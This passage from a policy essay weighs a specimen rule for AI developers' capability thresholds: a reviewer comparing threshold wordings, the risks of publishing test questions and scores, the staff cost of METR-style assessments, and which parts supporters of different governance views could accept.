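Registration made switching detectable, but switching continued because few people checked and little happened when someone did. A threshold policy should therefore assign someone to make the comparison. The specimen's reviewer could publish one with every determination. At seven hours per comparison, two determinations a year for each of five frontier developers would take only 70 hours a year.

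### What the rules would cost

One drawback is that a developer must wait at least two months to fix a real flaw in its threshold. The wait does little harm if the developer only has to keep extra logs, but needlessly delaying a large training run could be very expensive. Developers might respond by choosing a loose threshold from the start, and filling in the form perfectly would not prevent this.

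Publishing test questions also has risks. Later models can train on them, and questions about weapons could help an attacker. A developer could instead give the questions to the reviewer and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers could then confirm that the test had stayed the same without seeing it.

Scores are harder to protect, because rivals can learn from them. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The specimen's ratio would reveal less than the underlying scores, but rivals would still learn how quickly the developer was advancing.

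Checking the measurement behind two texts takes months, far longer than the hours needed to compare their wording. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same twice a year for each of five developers would take about 270 person-weeks a year, or more than five of METR's roughly 35 staff working full-time. Those staff would have less time to develop better tests, and Anthropic made the same complaint about its old three-month schedule.

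### What each view could accept

Supporters of all four views could accept a stated boundary, a dated baseline, an elicitation standard and results under both wordings, since these only make a developer's claims easier to check. People who favour training compute would want the threshold to use it instead of benchmark scores, which depend on elicitation. They could still accept the specimen if training compute determined which developers had to use it.

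People would disagree more about the default and the consequence. Those who want fixed triggers would insist on both, and would probably want stricter limits on adding tests. Those who prefer judgement would object to a 25% cut-off and an automatic halt. Karnofsky's argument that harsh consequences distort assessments applies here, though less strongly than under Anthropic's old policy, because the developer could not rule out a crossing on its own. He and others who prefer judgement could more easily accept a version in which a crossing required logs and a published argument but no halt.

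People who want outside control would welcome the reviewer but find the amendment rule too weak, because a developer could still adopt any wording after 60 days. They would want a regulator to be able to veto any loosening of the definition. A developer could adopt the rest of the specimen voluntarily, but a lasting veto would need a law or a binding contract, because the developer could withdraw a veto it had granted voluntarily.
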